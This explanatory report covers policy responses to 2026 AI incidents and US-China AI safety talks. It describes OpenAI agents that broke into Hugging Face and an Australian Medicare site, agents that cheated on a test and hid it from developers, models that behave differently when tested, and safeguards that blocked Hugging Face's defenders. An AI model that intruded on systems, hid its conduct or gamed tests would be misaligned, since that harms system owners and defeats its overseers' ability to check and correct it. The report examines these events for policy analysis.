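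On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling on companies to improve AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) also mentions a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers. Donald Trump made his "hoax" remark two days after the essay, but within three weeks he had announced the Super Intelligence Force.

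OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion in September, and Albanese announced it on the 24th. He complained that the company had taken "way too long". Six days later Hawley's Senate subcommittee held the hearing at which Painter testified. By 10 November Australia had completed a rapid review of its arrangements and accepted all 18 recommendations.

### What caused the reaction?

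Coxon's resignation may have caused the response in Congress. Senators had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, but Hawley's letter to OpenAI is dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts. The Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, wrote only that lawmakers "appear to be responding" to him.

The timing has other explanations. Congress is normally in recess for most of August. METR published its investigation of the attack on 26 August, with much that the public had not known in July. Hawley gave "new, disturbing evidence" as his reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, says that Hawley used the recent warnings about existential risk to support an inquiry into the breach. Most likely, the attack gave Hawley something specific to investigate,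 and Coxon made that week a good time to do it. A draft of the letter from before 8 September would show that he would have acted anyway.

Coxon probably did more to enlarge Amodei's audience than to change his opinions. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. Pachocki had also argued for slowdowns before the resignation. Berkowitz writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

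The evidence of causation is much stronger in Australia. The government commissioned its review because of the Medicare intrusion, and nine months before the announcement it had chosen to rely on existing laws. It might eventually have changed its position for another reason, but it is hard to see why it would have done so that autumn.

Neither break-in was a focusing event in Birkland's sense when it happened. Nobody in the Australian government could react to the Medicare intrusion in June, and Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Officials reacted to the disclosures and to what insiders said about them, so OpenAI largely decided when its own failures would reach the agenda. Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that policymakers do not know how many such incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them. A duty to report would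 therefore help officials respond to each incident and also take some control over the agenda away from the companies.

A government can also learn of a danger from its own experts, as Britain's did from the AI Security Institute in November.

### How officials change the concern

Coxon and Amodei worried mainly that people would lose control of AI. Few governments have a ministry for that, so the concern usually goes to officials who deal with something similar, and they treat it as another example of the problems they already know.

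Hawley, whose subcommittee is part of the Senate's homeland security committee, called the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He wanted to discuss whether developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, or as he put it, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing laws on negligence and faulty products might already apply. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof of intent, so Ohm suggested strict liability when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, meaning the company would pay whether or not it was careless. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without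 merit".

| What the concern becomes | What a government gains | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Agencies with staff, money and legal powers | Dangers that involve no break-in |
| Incident reporting | Facts that only the developer has | Whatever the developer fails to notice |
| Testing | A chance to find a danger before release | Models that behave differently when tested |
| Liability | A financial reason for companies to take care | Harm too large for any company to pay for |

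Treating the problem as cybersecurity does provide protection. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators about an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That precaution works whether a person or a machine is behind the attack, so it is worth taking even if all fears of losing control of AI are wrong.

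But better passwords at Hugging Face would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from trying to cheat. If the agents had failed to get in, OpenAI would still have had models that hid their conduct from their developers, and perhaps nobody outside the company would have heard about it. AI that speeds up its own development inside a laboratory, Amodei's other concern, might never set off a security alarm.

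Proposals that don't clearly fall to any government agency are the most likely to be dropped. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked senators to preserve people's ability to inspect how a model reasons. A cybersecurity agency can tell a utility to change its passwords, but it has no say in how a laboratory trains a model to reason. When a senator asked how soon AI would communicate in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model the year before.

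The wording of a rule determines how much of the original concern it covers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the Australian review as saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. Misaligned behaviour means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Under that wording, a company might have to report that its agents had cheated on a test and hidden it, even if they had never left the company's own systems. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) uses the narrower term "breach" in its headline, and a law limited to breaches would not cover that case.

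Securitisation has another drawback when the threat to survival is a rival state. At the hearing, witnesses described AI systems that build their own successors, and the senators began to argue about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the country was "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put it at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government would let rogue agents loose in its own economy, given how severely it restricts the internet.

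The argument about China applies mainly to proposals that would slow American developers. Reporting an incident or paying for damage takes a careful company very little time, so a senator can support requiring both and still want the United States to win. This helps explain why safety concern reaches legislation more easily as reporting and liability rules than as a slowdown.

### What people want from AI regulation

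*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment on public preferences conducted in December 2025, before any of these events. The researchers surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from every pair.

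The proposals differed in only three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure how much each feature affects people's choices while the others vary.

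Proposals aimed at safety did better than those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly 56% to 44%. Government rules also did better than company rules, and international rules did better than national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and people could not choose between safety and innovation. If the whole gap comes from the other 57%, the gap there was 0.12 ÷ 0.57 = 0.21, or 21 points. So when people had to choose between the two aims, they picked safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

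The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, chance would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above Lundgren and Tallberg's 5% limit. Chinese respondents may therefore prefer safety slightly or not at all.

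Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Most ministers and advisers come from this group, so they may underestimate how much the public wants safety. This group was keener than others for governments rather than companies to set the rules. Political ideology made no difference.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences least well, even among Americans. But the phrase "people's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from an unfair manager or a biased police camera, so the result is weak evidence of public support for rules on frontier models.

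### Does the race argument change people's minds?

Lundgren and Tallberg did not test race framing. None of their proposals mentioned a foreign rival or included the argument politicians most often use against AI rules, that safety would make the country lose its lead. Someone who chose safety in the experiment might choose differently after reading that China would get ahead.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, others read about the risk of a catastrophic war, and a control group read neither. Everyone then said how much they agreed with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China.

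In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people who read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over military spending. Those who read a nationalist call to stay ahead supported the two about equally, as did the control group, so the nationalist message seems to have added little. But everyone had already heard that there was a race, so the experiment cannot show how hearing this affects opinion. Zhang and Dafoe also ran it four years before ChatGPT, and they asked about military spending, not about rules for American companies.

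A better test would be to describe the same safety law to randomly assigned groups. One group would read only the description, a second would also read that the law might let China take the lead, and a third could read that China was adopting a similar law. If support was lower in the second group than in the other two, that would suggest people object to acting alone rather than to the law itself.

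A more recent AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, gives some indirect evidence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

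Despite the framing of AI as a race, most Americans evidently don't think competition should come first. But people rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing between them. Someone who wants AI under human control might still oppose a particular law after hearing that it would help China. Some of the worry may also fade, since interviewing began less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, when AI was constantly in the news.

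### Why majority concern may not become law

Politicians respond more to issues that decide votes, which political scientists call salient, than to issues on which most people have an opinion. AP-NORC asked how important human control was among the aims of AI policy, but the answers give little evidence of how AI compares with prices or health care when people vote. There is also no obvious reward for either party in taking up the issue. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

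A frontier AI developer may have billions of dollars at stake in one clause of a bill, and it has the money to follow that clause through every draft after the public has lost interest. The industry also spends on elections through funds such as Leading the Future. It only has to persuade enough legislators that a particular rule is badly written, which is sometimes true, or that it would help China. It does not need to convince voters that AI is safe.

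The power to make American law is also divided. A bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so a determined minority can usually stop it. Hawley could open an investigation as chairman of a subcommittee, but he would need that support to make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. ABC News notes that members of both parties agree more guardrails are needed but still fail to pass even narrow ones. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but Congress did little to act on the recommendation.

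Sanders's bill shows why ambitious proposals face particular difficulty. It would stop advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written rules, but no such regulator exists and Trump has asked Congress not to create one. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but Sanders would still need the agreement of Trump, who wants to speed up development.

Australia's government had an easier task because Albanese leads the majority in the lower house, the intrusion happened on the government's own website, and the company responsible was foreign. He accepted the review's recommendations less than seven weeks after announcing the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". But the review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, and The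 Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that new laws would start in 2027. Until then, companies can argue about the details, and voters may lose interest.

### Do the companies' warnings serve their own interests?

Sceptics say AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and a reputation for building world-changing technology could be worth a great deal at such a time. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya instead accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Even Musk's support had a commercial side, since Anthropic is a large customer of his data centres.

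The remedies Anthropic proposed suit it in some ways. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. She also wanted a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. Such a law would be easier for a rich company to comply with than for a new one, and perhaps hardest for developers who release open models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

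The marketing explanation fits the rest of the evidence less well. A company that thought rogue agents were good publicity would have little reason to leave the Australian government uninformed for so long. OpenAI's disclosures brought it a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, though he reportedly kept some in OpenAI. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coming from a former employee, that remark is damaging to a company that markets itself on safety, and it is direct testimony that competition reduces caution, at least inside companies.

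Officials do not have to take the companies' word for everything. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with a forensic investigation of the Medicare intrusion. The least certain part of Amodei's warning is his forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He presents this as a worry, and nobody can check it the way investigators can check a server log.

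A legislator can accept that the break-ins happened without accepting Anthropic's remedies. The objection that Anthropic is acting in its own interest is strongest against rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. It is weaker against the proposal to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, because Amodei committed Anthropic to this before asking governments to require it of the others.

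## Can rival governments cooperate on safety while they compete?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, even as the United States restricted the chips China could buy. Rival governments can evidently cooperate on AI safety to some extent. But these two have so far agreed only on measures that slow neither country down, and they have not said publicly how the warnings will work.

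### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments first tried to cooperate through a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, partly to make itself a centre of AI safety. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also supported an international scientific report on those risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

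The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to limiting development. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define a level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own level.

France devoted much of the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris to investment, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The United States gave no detailed explanation. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states. Dario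 Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" to address the risks of AI.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focusing on development and giving more countries access to AI. The United States and Britain both endorsed the summit's declaration this time. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could hold that position and still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary.

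| Summit | Main subject | Who signed the main government statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Frontier risk | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, 2024 | Frontier risk, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, 2025 | Opportunity and the public interest | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain |
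| New Delhi, 2026 | Development and access | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |

Frontier risk became less prominent as the number of signatories grew, partly because American politics changed and partly because more governments were invited. A government with no frontier laboratory has more to gain from discussing access to chips and models than from discussing how companies in California and Beijing should test their models. A large meeting is also a poor place to negotiate over those companies, since only two governments have power over most of them.

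### How Washington and Beijing started talking again

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, even this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because it would set China apart from Russia.

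Official talks on AI safety then stopped until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen. But both encourage open models, which terrorists could download, and neither has explained how it would reconcile these aims.

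Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was only the first under Trump. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

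The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That probably made agreement easier, because each side could discuss accidents without conceding anything in their main dispute. But the talks therefore did not cover the AI policy Beijing most wanted to change. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week.

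On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI, as it was. "That is China's position also," he wrote, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Trump was right that Beijing did not want a slowdown, but it did not share his general dislike of rules. China requires reviews of public AI services, and Xi was asking for more coordination on safety.

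After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Yet the White House had said that the leaders agreed to use "SI", Trump's term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments did not sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, so the promise exists only in their own announcements. The disagreement over the term is harmless, but it shows how differently two governments can describe such a promise.

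They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

### What the companies asked the Security Council to do

The day before the summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that build a global alert system.

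Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. As Roytburg observes, this undercuts the industry's usual claim that competition makes slowing down impossible. Altman's statement is weaker evidence about countries, because a company can pause for a few weeks without letting a rival state take the lead.

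Bengio told the council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". He asked for more than Xi did by including "demonstrably", since a government can promise control without proving that it has any.

The Security Council can impose duties on every member of the UN. In 2004, it required all countries to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could cover AI systems that help make such weapons. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, and Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

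Washington and Beijing have in effect begun with the last step of Amodei's plan, the alerts, and limited it to themselves.

### What has happened since

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing practices would go further than the September announcement, which mentioned only an exchange of views.

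A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

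For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a human would react too slowly. A rule requiring human control over every military decision would forbid these guns, while a rule covering only major actions probably would not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

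On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The meeting went ahead anyway, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The two governments seem able to keep safety talks separate from the chip dispute, at least while the talks require little of either.

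### China's new organisation and the denial of technology

China has also been building its own forum. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, mostly from the Global South, or 29 countries including China. Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI without depending on a few American companies.

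The political scientist Elif Davutoğlu anticipated this contest a year earlier. When the two governments published rival AI plans in July 2025, *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* described them as competing over who would write the rules. China's plan referred to cooperation and equal access, but also served to make its state-led approach respectable abroad. An organisation of 29 countries gives China a group of governments that may support its proposals elsewhere.

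Pakistan, a founding member, made the group's main objection to Western safety proposals at the Security Council. Its foreign minister wanted people to keep control of AI, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as criticism of both American chip controls and rules that would favour a few leading companies over open models.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the council an example of the second problem. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A hospital in a poor country could face the same difficulty during a cyberattack, with less money and fewer engineers to find an alternative.

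The objection is strong against rules that decide who may have a technology, but much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which takes nothing from poorer countries and could protect them. Safety rules are also meant to deny some access, since a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone runs it.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A comparable offer for AI might combine limits on the most dangerous capabilities with cheap access to computing power and safe models. American proposals have mostly left out such access, and China's 5,000 training places for developing countries are a small step toward it.

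### Do the two countries fear the same things?

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground between the two countries in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies and companies' own rules. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted their contents by the risks named and the approaches to governing AI proposed. They then rated the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

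The research found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Writers in both countries worried about unreliable systems and algorithms that nobody can explain. They agreed that many groups should take part in governing AI, and that AI itself can make people safer.

These results suggest subjects that officials could discuss without immediately arguing. But Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents before Trump revoked Biden's AI order and before China wrote loss of control into its safety frameworks, so both sets are out of date.

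Shared worries are also a weaker reason to cooperate than they seem. A country can make its algorithms easier to explain on its own, so agreement on that topic creates little need for a treaty. Governments need each other most when one country's mistake can hurt another, as when an AI agent breaks into foreign computers or an early-warning system misreads an accident as an attack. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see the best prospects for cooperation in two such areas, cybersecurity and crisis communication.

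### Which measures work without trust?

A government deciding whether to sign an agreement with a rival has to consider what it would lose if the rival cheated.

| Measure | Loss to an honest country if its rival cheats | How easily it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Little; it gets no warning, as before | Fairly easily if the damage reaches it |
| Sharing test methods | Some technical knowledge | Partly, by trying the methods |
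| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Protection it was counting on | With great difficulty |
| Human control of major attacks | Possibly speed in a war | With great difficulty |
| Limit on training larger models | Possibly its lead | Partly, by watching chips and data centres |

Warnings are the easiest form of cooperation to accept because both sides gain from an honest one. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and attack a Chinese power company. Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message would help Chinese engineers stop the agents and could prevent retaliation. If the United States stayed silent, China would be no worse off than it is without a channel for warnings.

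The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline helps only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that a government may not know when a company has lost control of its agents, whereas a nuclear-armed state normally knows when it has launched a missile. OpenAI, for example, took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Neither country has a general national law requiring developers to report such incidents, so the channel would work much better if each government first required its own companies to report them quickly.

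A limit on development is much harder to accept. Suppose both countries agree to stop training larger models, but one secretly continues. If the other finds out after a month, it can start again having lost about a month, but if it finds out after 18 months, it may not be able to catch up. Inspectors therefore have to catch a large violation well before it produces a decisive lead, though they don't have to catch every violation. For this reason, restraint in some race models depends on competitors being able to watch each other.

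Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A laboratory can also improve a model with better algorithms, without building a new data centre. Inspectors inside the data centre would learn more, but they might also learn commercial and military secrets, and American companies already accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models.

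The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases. But the two countries had already been negotiating over nuclear weapons for almost two decades, and their inspectors could check compliance by counting missiles.

Amodei's suggested starting point, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, falls between warnings and limits. Governments would sign it readily, because most don't want such weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it. The ban Amodei suggests would be more useful if it required steps that others could check, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

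### Does rivalry prevent agreement or encourage it?

There is good evidence that rivalry hinders cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments went two years without official talks on AI safety, and their most specific promise about weapons covered a decision that neither would have wanted to leave to a machine. Trump also told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Negotiating limits would be harder still, as Beijing showed that month when it rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown.

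The opposite view is that rivals have the most reason to talk, because they are the most likely to misread each other. Scott also points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race helped produce the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The two superpowers signed it while they were still competing, two years before the first Moon landing. The treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit and claims to own the Moon, but it did not require either country to slow its rocket programme. The example is therefore better evidence that rivals can agree to limit dangerous conduct than that they can agree to slow down.

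Competition may even have made the United States willing to talk. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They had a patriotic reason to think so. But better Chinese models do give the United States a stronger safety interest in talking, because an accident involving a more capable model is more likely to cause serious harm abroad.

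Rivalry thus affects what governments agree on more than whether they agree. The United States and China have accepted measures that reduce the risk of misunderstanding but avoided any that would slow them down. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued before the September meeting that they should at least discuss a coordinated pace, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns. That step is modest enough to be realistic. The incident channel needs such a definition anyway, and officials would need one to say what a slowdown was meant to prevent.

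Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries could name the offices that will run the channel, list the incidents that count and hold a practice alert without either losing any of its lead.
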